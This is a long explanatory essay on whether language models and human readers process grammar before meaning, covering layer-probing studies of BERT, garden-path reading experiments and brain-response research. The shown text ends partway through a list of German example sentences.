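# Is there a real processing order of syntax and meaning in language models?

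## What would it mean for a language model to process syntax before meaning?

A language model is a neural network that has learned, from large amounts of text, to predict missing or upcoming words. It processes text in successive steps called layers, and researchers have searched those layers for the categories that linguists use to describe sentences. An influential paper, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), reported that in BERT, a model from Google, information about grammar becomes available in earlier layers than information about meaning. The "pipeline" in the title refers to older language software, which often ran separate programs in the same order. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) still uses this scheme, mapping a geometric pattern in the layers of several models onto it. The order also resembles one side of a long dispute in psycholinguistics,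 the experimental study of how people use language, over whether readers work out the grammar of a sentence before they interpret it. How much this resemblance matters depends on what one counts as syntax, what one counts as meaning, and what "before" refers to.

### Syntax and meaning in one short sentence

The syntax of *Maria thanked her doctor* includes the class of each word: *Maria* is a proper noun, *thanked* a verb, *her* a possessive, and *doctor* a noun. It also includes how the words group into phrases. *Her doctor* is a noun phrase, which a single word could replace (*Maria thanked him*), and it combines with *thanked* to form a verb phrase. Syntax also includes dependencies, which are links between individual words. *Maria* is the subject of *thanked*, *doctor* is its object, and *her* attaches to *doctor*.

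The meaning of *Maria thanked her doctor* includes who did what to whom: Maria gives the thanks and the doctor receives them. It also includes which person each expression refers to. *Her* probably refers to Maria, though in a story about Maria's sick daughter it could refer to the daughter. Meaning also determines which other sentences are paraphrases. *Her doctor was thanked by Maria* reports the same event, although *her doctor* is now the subject. *Her doctor thanked Maria* uses the same four words but reports a different event.

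A sentence's syntax and meaning can vary separately. In *The Autonomy of Syntax*, Adger (2017) notes that *Anson likes Lilly* and *Anson is fond of Lilly* mean nearly the same thing, but only the first has a passive (*Lilly is liked by Anson*). He also cites *The child seems sleeping*, which English speakers can interpret but would not accept as grammatical.

Some labels could count as either syntax or meaning. The ending of *thanked* is part of the verb's form, but it also places the event in the past. *Doctor* is singular in form and refers to one person. An influential study of BERT by Jawahar and colleagues (2019) used five tests of "semantic" information, including tense, the number of the subject and the number of the object. After a reviewer questioned these labels, Niu, Lu and Penn, who had reanalysed that study, agreed in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022) that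 tense and number are arguably matters of syntax or word form.

Semantic roles, the labels for who did what to whom, raise a subtler problem. Researchers normally treat them as part of meaning, but in plain active sentences the one who acts is usually the subject, so a classifier can usually identify the actor by finding the subject. The two differ only in sentences like the passive one above.

Researchers disagree about which phenomena count as syntax. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 papers on syntax in language models, classifies negation as syntactic, along with words such as *ever* that need a negative or similar context. A 2024 benchmark by Waldis and colleagues puts negation under reasoning and words like *ever* under semantics. A finding that "syntax comes first" can therefore appear or disappear when a task moves from one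 category to another, with no change in the model, so it is safer to name the task.

### Layers, the residual stream and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Millière (2024) describes for linguists in *Language Models as Models of Language*. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are mostly whole words and sometimes fragments, and assigns each one a vector, a list of numbers. At layer 0, the vector reflects the word itself but not its neighbours. Each layer then updates every word's vector. A mechanism called attention computes a weighted mixture of information from other words, so a verb's vector can take up information about a distant subject. A further computation then works on each word separately. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. BERT comes in versions with 12 and 24 layers; GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has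 96.

A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, if h(ℓ) is a word's vector after layer ℓ and u(ℓ) is what that layer contributes, then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + u(ℓ),

and the final vector is the layer 0 vector plus the sum of all the contributions. This running total is the residual stream. It makes a transformer rather unlike an assembly line, where each station has only what the previous station hands over. Something that layer 2 writes into the stream can still be there at layer 20, and layer 20 can use it even if the seventeen layers between had nothing to do with it. Later layers can also overwrite what earlier ones wrote.

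Researchers find out what information a vector contains by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the vector. They run labeled sentences through the model, collect the vectors at a chosen layer, train the probe on them, and test it on new sentences. Tenney and colleagues kept the model fixed so that training the probe could not change the model's vectors to suit the task. If a probe can distinguish nouns from verbs at layer 3, the vectors at that layer carry information that separates the two. This doesn't show that the model uses that information, as Tenney and colleagues warned in their paper.

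### Across layers, across words, across training

In a language model, "first" can refer to the order of layers within a forward pass, the order of words in the sentence, or the order in which abilities emerge during training. The BERT result concerns the order of layers.

The order in which a model learns during training is the easiest sense of "before" to set aside. Graichen and colleagues, citing a review by Chang and Bergen, report that models acquire rich syntactic information early in training. This doesn't show which layers end up holding that information, since a model could learn grammar before meaning and still handle both in the same layers.

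The order of words is harder to separate from the order of layers, and the type of model matters. Most modern language models work from left to right. They learn by predicting the next word, and their attention can draw only on the current word and the words before it. BERT learned by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, and its attention runs in both directions.

The word *her* is an object pronoun in *Maria thanked her* and a possessive in *Maria thanked her doctor*. BERT processes the whole sentence at once, so *doctor* can change the vector for *her* from the first layer on, and a probe at *her* can detect the difference, possibly in an early layer. In a left-to-right model, the vector for *her* is the same in both sentences at every layer, because the text up to and including *her* is the same. No probe at that position can tell the two uses apart, since the information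 that *her* is a possessive becomes available only at *doctor*.

A second consequence is that a left-to-right model would go from grammar to meaning once per word, even if its early layers handled only grammar and its late layers only meaning. It would do so four times for *Maria thanked her doctor*, rather than parsing the whole sentence and then interpreting it. The model takes each word through every layer, so the vector for *Maria* can have passed through the last layer before the word *doctor* exists. (Computers often process the words of a given text in parallel for speed, with the same result.) The late layers at one word also cannot affect the early layers at the next, because attention at each layer draws on what the layer just below has produced for the preceding words. For example, an interpretation reached at layer 20 for *thanked* cannot influence layer 3 at *her*. A central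 question in the psycholinguistic dispute is whether people are similarly limited, or whether their first analysis of a new word can draw on what they have already understood.

These differences matter more because research has focused on two-directional models. In the review by Graichen and colleagues, 59% of studies look only at two-directional models, 28% look only at left-to-right ones, and 13% compare the two. BERT and its variants account for 58% of all the individual results. Much of what researchers know about grammar inside language models therefore comes from models that, unlike human listeners, have the end of the sentence available from the start.

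### Three claims about the order of layers

Suppose that probes can recover word classes and phrases at lower layers of a model than semantic roles and reference. This is a *read-out order*, the order across layers in which a given type of probe can recover information.

A stronger claim is that the model builds the information in that order, so that the layers that compute the grammatical analysis lie below the layers that compute the meaning. This is the *order of construction*, and read-out can mislead about it in either direction. A probe may find some information early because the model hardly has to build it. In the sentences that Tenney and colleagues used to follow individual cases through BERT, a probe could assign 89% of word classes correctly at layer 0, from the words alone, before any processing. Word class then "comes first" mainly because most words indicate their class on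 their own. Conversely, a layer may compute something in a form that a simple probe cannot decode, and the probe will then detect it only after a later layer has converted it.

The strongest claim is that there is a *dependence order*, meaning that the model must compute the syntax before it can compute the meaning. If so, removing the syntactic information should damage the meaning. The principle of compositionality, which Millière sets out, is a reasonable basis for expecting this, since it holds that the meaning of a complex expression follows from the meanings of its parts and the way syntax combines them. *Maria thanked her doctor* and *Her doctor thanked Maria* have the same parts but different meanings, so the computation has to use something about their arrangement. But the principle is about what determines a sentence's meaning and does not specify how a reader or a model works it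 out. Patients thank doctors more often than the reverse, so a system that relied only on plausibility would interpret the first sentence correctly without using grammar. Dependence may also be partial, holding for passives and other difficult sentences but not for the easy majority.

Dependence implies an order of construction, at least within a single forward pass, because a computation cannot use a result that does not exist yet. But neither an order of construction nor a read-out order implies dependence. Suppose a toy network receives ten digits, each 0 or 1, and each layer can only combine digits in pairs, recording 1 if their sum is odd and 0 if it is even. Finding whether the first two digits have an odd sum takes one layer. Finding the same for the other eight takes three, reducing eight digits to four, then two, then one. The network therefore constructs the first answer before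 the second, and a simple probe finds the first from layer 1 and the second at layer 3. Yet erasing the first answer leaves the second unchanged, because the network never uses the first to compute the second. The first answer comes earlier only because it takes fewer layers to compute.

Now let the hard task concern digits one to eight. The easy answer has become one of the four intermediate results on which the later layers build. A probe still finds the easy answer at layer 1 and the hard one at layer 3, but if one replaces the easy answer with the toss of a coin, the hard answer falls to chance. Judged by the probe, the two networks are identical. It takes an intervention to tell them apart. (A more powerful probe would confuse matters further, since it could do the additions itself and recover both answers from the raw digits at layer 0.)

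In a real model, meaning could depend on grammar, or grammar could simply become readable earlier on average. Identifying *thanked* as a verb takes little more than knowing the word, while finding out whom *her* refers to means comparing several words, perhaps several sentences. The verb label would therefore probably become readable first even in a model that resolved *her* without using word classes. Niu and colleagues argue that the order of the BERT tasks from grammar to meaning can also be read as an order of difficulty, and that the results fit equally well with syntactic and semantic information being present together throughout the layers. Tenney and colleagues found individual sentences that BERT resolved out of the usual sequence. These exceptions are compatible with an average order, but they rule out a strict dependence order if the early label needed the one that arrived late.

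Most of the evidence concerns the weakest of these claims. Graichen and colleagues found that only 19% of studies intervene on the model, and observation alone could not have distinguished the two toy networks.

### The autonomy of syntax is a different thesis

In linguistics, the autonomy of syntax is the thesis that the rules of sentence structure form a system of their own that cannot be reduced to meaning or to the probability of word sequences. It is easy to mistake for a claim about processing order. Noam Chomsky argued for the thesis in 1957 with *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*, which is nonsense but grammatical. *The autonomy of syntax* (Cheng, 2007) gives another example, from Dutch. In a main clause, the inflected verb must come second, whatever comes first, so Dutch speakers say the equivalent of "This book has Piet a few times read". The rule depends only on form, since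 it applies to any inflected verb and moving the verb doesn't change the meaning.

One objection comes from Bemba, a Bantu language whose verbs agree with their subjects. In certain relative clauses, a different agreement marker replaces the usual one, but only with the class of nouns that typically stands for single human beings, so a rule of grammar seems to depend on what a noun means. Cheng replies that a system can interact with others and still be separate, just as biologists treat vision as a separate system even though it interacts with emotion and recognition. The reply seems fair, though it makes the thesis harder to refute.

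Neither side of this argument makes a claim about timing. Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, wrote that a grammar "is not a model for a speaker or a hearer", and that the steps by which a grammar derives a sentence do not show how a hearer would derive it. Adger (2017), in *Syntax*, a blog post on the misunderstandings around the thesis, adds that the thesis allows frequency and processing to affect sentence structure in use. Someone could hold that the rules of Dutch word order make no reference to meaning and also that listeners use meaning from the first syllable to decide which rule applies. They could just as coherently hold that the rules do refer to meaning but that listeners only start using it later.

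In many grammatical theories, the steps of a derivation could hardly describe how people process sentences. Phillips and Lewis (2013), in *Derivational Order in Syntax*, point out that the most popular kind of theory starts from the most deeply embedded words, which are often near the end of the sentence, and works back towards the beginning. Phillips and Lewis object to separating grammar from its use. They see almost no evidence that people can assemble the same structure in more than one way, and they conclude that the grammar itself probably builds sentences roughly from left to right. If they are right, grammatical theory does describe something about real-time processing, but the order it describes would run across the words of the sentence and would not put syntax ahead of meaning.

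Some of the confusion comes from the word "autonomy", which brain researchers also use. Friederici (2010), in *Autonomy of syntactic processing and the role of Broca's area*, describes the early structuring of a sentence as probably an autonomous module in the brain's language system. That is a hypothesis about processing, and measurements of brain activity in the moments after a word could count against it. Cheng also applies psychological evidence to the grammatical thesis, but it comes from children who are still learning a language and from patients with brain damage. This evidence bears on whether grammar can develop or break down separately from interpretation, and both could happen even if a person never processed syntax before meaning within a sentence.

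## Do readers work out grammar before meaning?

Readers start to analyse a sentence before they reach its end, and sometimes their first analysis is wrong. In *The horse raced past the barn fell*, most people take *raced* to be the main verb and then have no place for *fell*. The sentence means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell. A sentence whose beginning suggests an analysis that a later word rules out is called a garden-path sentence. Psychologists find these sentences useful because readers' mistakes show what information they relied on. In syntax-first models of comprehension, readers use only grammatical information to choose their first analysis, while in interactive models, meaning, context and the frequency of words and constructions also influence the choice from the start.

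### Two meanings of "serial"

Psycholinguists often call a theory "serial", which can mean either that readers keep only one analysis of the sentence in mind at a time or that they work out the grammar before they consult the meaning. Neither claim implies the other. Someone who reads *The horse raced* might keep both analyses of *raced* in mind and rank them by grammatical simplicity alone. Another reader might commit to one analysis straight away, but choose it by thinking of what horses usually do.

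The comparison with language models depends on whether readers use meaning when they first analyze a new word. Syntax-first theorists hold that this first analysis doesn't use what readers have already understood, much as the early layers of a left-to-right model don't use output from the late layers at earlier words. How many analyses readers keep is a separate question, but some of the best-known evidence bears only on that.

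### The garden-path theory

Lyn Frazier and Janet Fodor (1978), in *The Sausage Machine*, proposed that people parse in two grammatical stages, first grouping a few neighbouring words at a time into phrases and then joining the phrases into a sentence. The garden-path theory grew out of this work. In this theory, readers pursue one analysis at a time, which they choose by two principles defined in Frazier and Rayner (1982), *Making and Correcting Errors during Sentence Comprehension*. Under *late closure*, readers attach each new word to the phrase or clause they are building, if the grammar allows it. Under *minimal attachment*, they add as few nodes as possible to the sentence's tree diagram, where a node is a unit such as a noun phrase or a clause.

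Late closure explains why readers have trouble with *Since Jay always jogs a mile seems like a short distance to him*. When they reach *a mile*, it could be the object of *jogs*, which would keep it in the verb phrase they are building, or the subject of a new clause. Late closure favours the object. But *seems* needs a subject, and the only candidate is *a mile*, so readers have to take it out of the verb phrase and start the main clause with it. If the sentence instead continues after *a mile* with *this seems like a short distance to him*, the first analysis was right.

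Minimal attachment applies to *The second wife will claim the inheritance belongs to her*. After *claim*, readers can attach *the inheritance* directly to the verb phrase as an object. To treat it as the subject of *belongs*, they would need an extra node for the clause *the inheritance belongs to her*. So they adopt the object analysis, then discover at *belongs* that it is wrong. Readers follow both principles because taking the analysis they can finish first lets them keep up with the incoming words.

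Frazier and Rayner tested the two principles by recording the eye movements of 16 students. Each student read 16 sentences of the *jogs* type and 16 of the *claim* type, mixed with 72 others. The analysis that the principles predict was correct for half of the test sentences and wrong for the other half. The ambiguous phrase was either short (*a mile*) or long (*a mile and a half*), and none of the sentences had commas.

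In the long *jogs* sentences, reading took 68 milliseconds per letter when the sentence overturned the favoured analysis and 50 when it confirmed it. In the long *claim* sentences, the figures were 61 and 45. The slowdown began when readers reached the words that overturned the analysis. In the long *jogs* sentences, their last fixation (a pause of the eye on one spot) before those words averaged 236 milliseconds, and their first fixation on them averaged 301. Readers did not slow down in the ambiguous phrase, where all versions of the *jogs* sentences took between 35 and 42 milliseconds per letter on the first pass. About half of all backward eye movements landed in that phrase, often directly from the words that overturned the analysis, so readers seem to have known quickly where they had gone wrong.

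Frazier and Rayner took these results as evidence against two rival accounts, in which readers either work out all analyses equally or put off the decision until they have enough information. Under either account, one continuation should not be harder than the other. This argument is fair against the simplest versions of those accounts, which Frazier and Rayner acknowledged were the ones they tested. But a reader who keeps both analyses and ranks the object analysis higher would also slow down at *seems*. Clark and Gibson (1988) developed one parallel alternative to the serial models in *A Parallel Model For Adult Sentence Processing*.

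The experiment doesn't show whether readers used meaning. A mile is a natural thing to jog, and an inheritance is a natural thing to claim, so readers who relied on plausibility would have made the same mistakes in the same places as readers who counted nodes. When the ambiguous phrase was short, a wrong analysis barely slowed reading (57 against 55 milliseconds per letter in the *jogs* sentences, 51 against 49 in the *claim* sentences). Frazier and Rayner suggested that interpretation might lag slightly behind grammar, so that readers could correct a short phrase before they had interpreted it wrongly. That would be a syntax-first order, but they also offered a more ordinary explanation, which is that the last word or two are still fresh in memory and easy to revise.

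### Evidence that context acts early

The case for the interactive view began with research on speech. In *Sentence Perception as an Interactive Parallel Process*, William Marslen-Wilson (1975) asked people to repeat recorded sentences aloud as they heard them. The quickest stayed about a quarter of a second behind the speaker. Some of the longer words had one wrong syllable, which made them nonsense. People often said the correct word instead, without pausing, and mostly when it fitted both the grammar and the meaning of the sentence. They were therefore using meaning within a fraction of a second. Any delay between analysing grammar and interpreting meaning must be short, but the experiment doesn't rule one out. It tested word recognition, and people could have analysed the grammar of the earlier words first and interpreted them a moment later, still in time to correct the altered word.

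In *The Lexical Nature of Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution*, Maryellen MacDonald, Neal Pearlmutter and Mark Seidenberg (1994) proposed a general theory in which choosing between two structures is much like choosing between two senses of a word. Someone who knows the verb *examined* also knows how often it occurs as a past tense (*she examined it*) and as a passive participle (*it was examined*), and what kinds of things examine and are examined. All of this knowledge becomes active as soon as the reader recognises the word. The theory is called constraint-based because this knowledge acts as a set of constraints, and each possible analysis gains or loses strength according to how well it satisfies them. Unlike the garden-path theory, it holds that readers consider several analyses at once and use meaning from the beginning.

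A year later, in *Integration of Visual and Linguistic Information in Spoken Language Comprehension*, Michael Tanenhaus and colleagues (1995) used a table with objects on it as the context. They tracked the eyes of people following instructions such as *Put the apple on the towel in the box*. At first, *on the towel* sounds like where the apple should go. When the table held one apple, lying on a towel, as well as an empty towel and a box, people often looked at the empty towel, as the garden-path theory would predict. When there were two apples and only one was on a towel, they seldom did. They took *on the towel* to mean which apple to pick up.

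The words are the same in both cases, so grammar alone cannot explain the difference in where people looked. The method became popular as the "visual world paradigm". Researchers who use it treat eye movements as evidence of which interpretations listeners build, and when (Ferreira et al., 2013). It has a weakness as a test of the first analysis, however, because people could see the table before the sentence ended. Two apples make it likely that the speaker will have to say which one is meant, so people might have expected a description before hearing any ambiguous words. Even so, in a strict syntax-first model, such an expectation cannot affect the choice of the first analysis. To keep the model, one would have to assume that listeners made the wrong choice and corrected it before their eyes moved.

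### *The evidence examined by the lawyer*

The longest-running argument over whether readers use meaning to work out grammar is about sentences like the one about the horse. It began when Rayner, Carlson and Frazier (1983) compared *The florist sent the flowers was very pleased* with *The performer sent the flowers was very pleased*. In both, *sent the flowers* means "who was sent the flowers". Performers often receive flowers and florists usually send them, so readers who used this knowledge should have found the performer sentence easier. *Eye movements in reading and information processing*, a review of Rayner's work by Clifton, Ferreira and colleagues (2015), reports that *was very* disrupted reading equally in both. Plausibility had an effect later, when readers paraphrased the performer sentence correctly more often. Rayner and his colleagues concluded that people first build the simplest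 structure and then use meaning to revise it.

The test was rather weak, because performers can send flowers too. Nothing about the words *the performer sent* suggests a passive, and the difference between the two sentences emerges only at *the flowers*, after readers have had to decide about the verb. Ferreira and Clifton (1986), in *The independence of syntactic processing*, chose a stronger contrast:

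- *The defendant examined by the lawyer turned out to be unreliable.*
- *The evidence examined by the lawyer turned out to be unreliable.*

Evidence, unlike a defendant, cannot examine anything. If readers use this fact at once, they should see that *examined* is passive in the sentence about evidence, and *by the lawyer* should cause no trouble. Under minimal attachment, readers should go wrong in both sentences, because a main clause needs only a noun phrase and a verb phrase, while the passive analysis needs a whole clause inside the noun phrase. To measure the trouble, Ferreira and Clifton included unambiguous versions with *that was* before the verb.

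Readers took longer over *by the lawyer* in the ambiguous versions than in the unambiguous ones, and the difference was about the same for *evidence* as for *defendant*. This is striking because readers had also slowed down at *examined* when it followed *evidence*. They had apparently noticed that evidence cannot examine anything, yet they were still surprised to learn that someone else had done the examining.

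Trueswell, Tanenhaus and Garnsey (1994), in *Semantic influences on parsing*, repeated the experiment with four changes. They chose inanimate nouns that were unlikely subjects for the verb that followed, which ruled out phrases like *the car towed*, since cars can tow things. They also added a comparison with verbs such as *stolen*, whose form can only be a participle, made the *by* phrases more uniform, and kept all the critical words on one line of the screen. In two eye-tracking experiments, readers now showed clear signs of difficulty only with the sentences that had animate nouns, so meaning did seem to guide them if it was strong enough.

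Other studies found that the effect of inanimate nouns also depends on the verb and on how much text readers can see. *Modeling the Influence of Thematic Fit (and Other Constraints)* (McRae, Spivey-Knowlton and Tanenhaus, 1998) reviews several of them. Ferreira and Clifton used verbs whose *-ed* form is usually a past tense, which favours the wrong analysis. Trueswell (1996) found that inanimate nouns removed the difficulty for verbs whose *-ed* form is usually a participle, but not for verbs whose *-ed* form is usually a past tense. Burgess, Tanenhaus and Hoffman (1994) showed sentences two words at a time, so that *examined* and *by* appeared together, and inanimate nouns eliminated the difficulty. When they showed one word at a time, the nouns' effect was weaker and came later. In normal reading, people often see a short word like *by* in their peripheral vision while they are looking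 at the verb.

Clifton, Traxler and colleagues (2003) replied for the syntax-first side in *The use of thematic role information in parsing*. They ran two eye-tracking experiments using materials from Trueswell and colleagues, with subjects like *the man paid* and *the ransom paid*. They varied whether the subject was animate, whether the sentence was ambiguous, and whether readers could preview the next words. Ambiguous sentences disrupted reading in every case. In the second experiment, people with high and low verbal working memory behaved similarly.

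How far this contradicts the 1994 result depends on the measure. According to Clifton and Ferreira's 2015 review, Trueswell and colleagues found a marginal reduction in the disruption, mainly in first-pass times (the time readers spend on a phrase before leaving it), whereas the 2003 study found no such reduction in other measures, especially in how often readers jumped back to earlier words. The review concludes that plausibility did not affect the first analysis and only made some sentences easier to understand eventually. McRae and colleagues, by contrast, describe the 1994 result as a "clear interaction" between animacy and ambiguity. Neither account is independent, since Clifton and Ferreira ran the 1986 experiment and Tanenhaus, one of McRae's colleagues, co-wrote the 1994 study.

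Both results can be real. Inanimate subjects may shorten the first look at *by the lawyer* while some readers still jump back to check. The 2003 study also found, in relatively late measures, that an animate subject made the ambiguity especially hard to overcome. Both accounts of reading can explain this whole pattern. If readers weigh all the evidence together, an inanimate subject should reduce the disruption without eliminating it, because most sentences that start with a noun and an *-ed* verb continue as main clauses. If readers choose by grammar and then revise, an inanimate subject should speed up the revision, and a quick enough revision would shorten first-pass times.

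Binder, Duffy and Rayner (2001) ran a bolder test, of whether meaning can make a simple sentence hard to read. They used sentences like *The patient cured the inexperienced doctor*. Since patients rarely cure anyone, readers should take *the patient cured* to be about a patient whom somebody cured and then stumble over the ordinary main clause, particularly if the preceding text has mentioned two patients. In three experiments, readers didn't stumble. This is hard to explain in an interactive theory, where meaning can outweigh structure. An interactive theorist can answer that the preference for main clauses is very strong. In a set of texts that McRae and colleagues cite, 92% of sentences that began with a noun phrase and an *-ed* verb continued as main clauses. But if that preference always outweighs meaning, it is hard to distinguish from a grammatical principle.

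### Why reading times rarely settle it

To make the disagreement exact, McRae and colleagues built both theories as computer models and compared them with the same reading times. The subject of every test sentence was a person, but some subjects were more likely than others to be on the receiving end of the verb. Crooks typically get arrested, for example, while cops typically do the arresting, so students read both *The crook arrested by the detective was guilty of taking bribes* and *The cop arrested by the detective was guilty of taking bribes*. The students saw two words at a time, and from each reading time the researchers subtracted the time the same words took in a version with *who was* before the verb.

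| Extra reading time in the ambiguous version | *arrested by* | *the detective* | *was guilty* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The crook* | 61 ms | 32 ms | about 0 |
| *The cop* | 24 ms | over 40 ms | over 40 ms |

At first sight the left-hand column looks like a failure of the interactive theory. Knowing that crooks get arrested should help, yet *arrested by* cost readers more time after *the crook*. The model shows why it need not be a failure. Two analyses, main clause and relative clause, compete for strength. Each source of evidence c (a constraint) divides its support between the analyses, with a share S(c, a) for analysis a, and has a weight w(c). The strength of an analysis is the weighted sum of its shares:

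I(a) = Σ w(c) × S(c, a).

The model then increases each S(c, a) by I(a) × w(c) × S(c, a) and rescales the shares so that they again add up to 1. This shifts each constraint towards the analysis that is ahead. The cycle repeats until one analysis passes a threshold, which becomes easier to reach over time. The number of cycles represents the extra reading time.

Four constraints apply at *arrested by*. The general preference for main clauses gives the relative clause a share of 0.08, the verb form gives it 0.67, and the word *by* gives it 0.8. The fit between noun and verb gives it about 0.83 for nouns like *crook* and 0.22 for nouns like *cop*. The researchers measured this fit by asking people how common it is for a crook or a cop to arrest someone or be arrested. With the study's weights, the relative clause starts at about 0.52 for *crook* and 0.35 for *cop*. The crook sentence begins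 almost as a tie, so the competition is long and reading is slow, but the correct analysis wins and the rest of the sentence is easy. The cop sentence settles quickly on the wrong analysis, and readers have trouble later. A slow reading time can therefore mean that the reader is making a mistake, correcting one or avoiding one.

McRae and colleagues built the syntax-first model from the same parts as the interactive model, but the preference for main clauses acted first and everything else came in after a delay. When the delay lasted until the next pair of words, the syntax-first model fitted the readings badly, with an average error of 19.35 model cycles against 4.60 for the interactive model. When they shortened the delay to an estimated 10 to 25 milliseconds, the error fell to 5.34. When they also fitted the weights separately for each model, the errors were nearly equal, at 2.77 for syntax-first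 and 2.61 for interactive.

This experiment ruled out the possibility that readers ignore meaning for a whole word or two, because a delay that long would have shown. It could not rule out a delay of 10 to 25 milliseconds, since a single fixation in Frazier and Rayner's study lasted around 250. A reader could have chosen an interpretation by grammar, noticed the problem and changed course before the eye moved on, and the record would contain only one slightly longer fixation. Self-paced reading, in which people press a button for each new piece of text, adds the time of the button press to each measurement.

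McRae and colleagues still preferred the interactive model because it could also match how people completed fragments such as *The crook arrested ...* with no time pressure. People treated the verb as passive in 22% of completions after nouns like *crook* and 1% after nouns like *cop*. The interactive model could match these figures with the weights that best fitted the reading times. The syntax-first model, with its own best weights, put the passive analysis above 50% for *crook*. This counts against the short delay if people weigh evidence in the same way when they read and when they complete a sentence without time pressure. That assumption is simple, but someone who believes in a separate first stage has little reason to accept it.

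### Race models and good-enough processing

Some theories keep the idea from Frazier's garden-path theory that readers adopt one analysis at a time, but let meaning influence the first choice. In the unrestricted race model of Roger van Gompel, Martin Pickering and Matthew Traxler, the possible analyses race each other, and any kind of information, including meaning, can speed one up. Readers adopt only the winner and have to start again if it turns out to be wrong.

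The race model predicts that people will read a sentence faster if it stays ambiguous to the end than if its ending rules out one analysis. If each analysis wins about half the time, readers of a disambiguated sentence will have to revise their first analysis about half the time, while readers of an ambiguous one never will, because either analysis is acceptable. In *Reanalysis in Sentence Processing* (2001), van Gompel and his co-authors tested sentences like *The hunter killed only the poacher with the rifle*, where either man could have the rifle. They compared it with *the leopard with the rifle*, where the rifle must be the hunter's, and *the leopard with the scars*, where the scars must be the leopard's. If analyses compete, as McRae and colleagues assumed, the ambiguous sentence should be the slowest when the analyses are evenly matched. Under minimal attachment, readers should always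 start by giving the hunter the rifle, so the ambiguous sentence should be no easier than *the leopard with the rifle*. People read the ambiguous sentence faster than both of the others, as the race model predicts.

Another possible explanation is that readers of the ambiguous sentence don't bother to resolve the ambiguity. In *Underspecification of Syntactic Ambiguities*, Swets and colleagues (2008) varied the questions people answered after reading similar sentences. People read the ambiguous sentences faster when the questions were superficial, but this advantage largely disappeared when the questions were about the ambiguity. It is hard to see why the questions would affect a race between analyses, unless expecting a difficult question also makes people check the winning analysis.

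Readers who leave a structure undecided fit the idea of good-enough processing, developed by Fernanda Ferreira and others. On this view, people often build only as much of an analysis as they need, and the result may be incomplete or even inconsistent. The best-known evidence comes from Christianson and colleagues (2001), who asked questions after garden-path sentences such as *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods*. Many people answered yes to *Did the man hunt the deer?*, although the sentence doesn't say what he hunted. Because they might have used common sense to infer that a man hunting near a deer was after it, Christianson and colleagues also tested verbs like *dress*. In *While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed*, Anna dressed herself, so someone who answers that she dressed the baby is presumably still relying on the first, mistaken analysis. They concluded that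 readers often revise only part of that analysis, and that the length of the ambiguous phrase and the plausibility of the mistake affect how likely a full revision is.

Good-enough processing does not settle whether grammar or meaning comes first. Readers could start with grammar and then fail to finish the repair, or they could start with a rough guess from the meanings of the words. Good-enough processing is more relevant to whether meaning depends on grammar. If people can still believe that Anna dressed the baby after finishing a sentence whose grammar excludes that reading, then what they understand does not always follow from a complete and correct parse. The mistaken belief still depends partly on grammar, though, because it comes from a structure in which *the baby* is the object of *dressed*.

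In *When the LM Misunderstood the Human Chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked people and a large set of language models the same kind of comprehension question about garden-path sentences. Both had trouble with particular constructions, and some models' answers correlated strongly with people's. This similarity is in the final interpretation, and a system that used grammar first could reach the same wrong answer about Anna as one that used all the available information at once.

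According to Clifton and Ferreira's 2015 review, psycholinguists had moved on from the question of whether comprehension is modular or fully interactive, without fully absorbing some of Rayner's later findings. Psycholinguists broadly agreed that many kinds of information affect how people read a sentence. It was still unclear whether grammar had a head start too short for eye movements to reveal, and some researchers looked for one in the brain's electrical responses to single words.

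## Does human brain activity show syntax before meaning?

To test whether the brain processes syntax before meaning, researchers record voltage continuously from electrodes on the scalp. This recording, called an electroencephalogram (EEG), lets them follow the brain's response to a word without waiting for the reader to move an eye or press a button.

### How researchers find the response to a word

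A single word changes the voltage by only a few microvolts, far less than the brain's other activity does. Researchers therefore present dozens of sentences of the same kind, cut out the stretch of recording around the critical word in each, line up the stretches at the moment the word appeared, and average them. If stretch i consists of the response to the word, s(t), plus unrelated activity, nᵢ(t), the average of N stretches is

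s(t) + (1/N) Σ nᵢ(t).

At any given moment the unrelated activity is positive in some stretches and negative in others, so most of it cancels out. Averaging N sentences shrinks its typical size by a factor of √N, or about nine for 80 sentences. The remaining curve is the event-related potential (ERP), which researchers have used to study language since the 1980s, as Kaan (2007) recounts in *Event-Related Potentials and Language Processing*. Because voltage also drifts, they usually subtract the average voltage over a short period just before the word, the baseline, from the whole curve. Then they compare the curves for different kinds of sentence.

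Two of the three brain responses that matter for the order of syntax and meaning are the N400 and the P600. The N400 is a negative wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins, usually between 300 and 500. It is large for the last word of *He spread the warm bread with socks*, an example from Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard (1980), and smaller when a word is predictable or follows a related word. The P600 is a positive wave that starts at about 500 milliseconds and can last until 1,000 or later. Lee Osterhout and Phillip Holcomb (1992) found it at *to* in *The broker persuaded to sell the stock*, where readers have taken *persuaded* for the main verb, as they do with *raced* in *The horse raced past the barn fell*.

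The early left anterior negativity (ELAN) is a negative wave over the left front of the head, between about 100 and 300 milliseconds. *The Linguistic Processes Underlying the P600* (Gouvea et al., 2010) gives the example *The students enjoyed Bill's of review the play*. A noun or an adjective should follow *Bill's*, and *of* is neither. If the brain registers the error within 300 milliseconds but takes 400 milliseconds to react to *socks*, it seems to check grammar before meaning.

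### Friederici's three phases

Angela Friederici turned this difference in timing into a model of comprehension in *Towards a neural basis of auditory sentence processing* (2002). In the first phase, from 100 to 300 milliseconds, the brain identifies a word's class and uses it to build a phrase with the neighbouring words. An ELAN means this step has failed. From 300 to 500 milliseconds, the brain processes the word's meaning and, in parallel, relations such as subject-verb agreement. The N400 reflects difficulty with meaning, while agreement errors can produce a negative wave at the left front of the head, later than the ELAN. From 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, the brain combines the results and revises them if necessary, which produces the P600.

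The model includes a claim about dependence as well as timing. If a word doesn't fit into a phrase, the second phase cannot proceed, so the brain should not react to the word's meaning at all. Friederici and her collaborators tested this with German sentences of four kinds:

- *Die Bluse wurde oft gebügelt* ("The blouse was often ironed"), which is correct.
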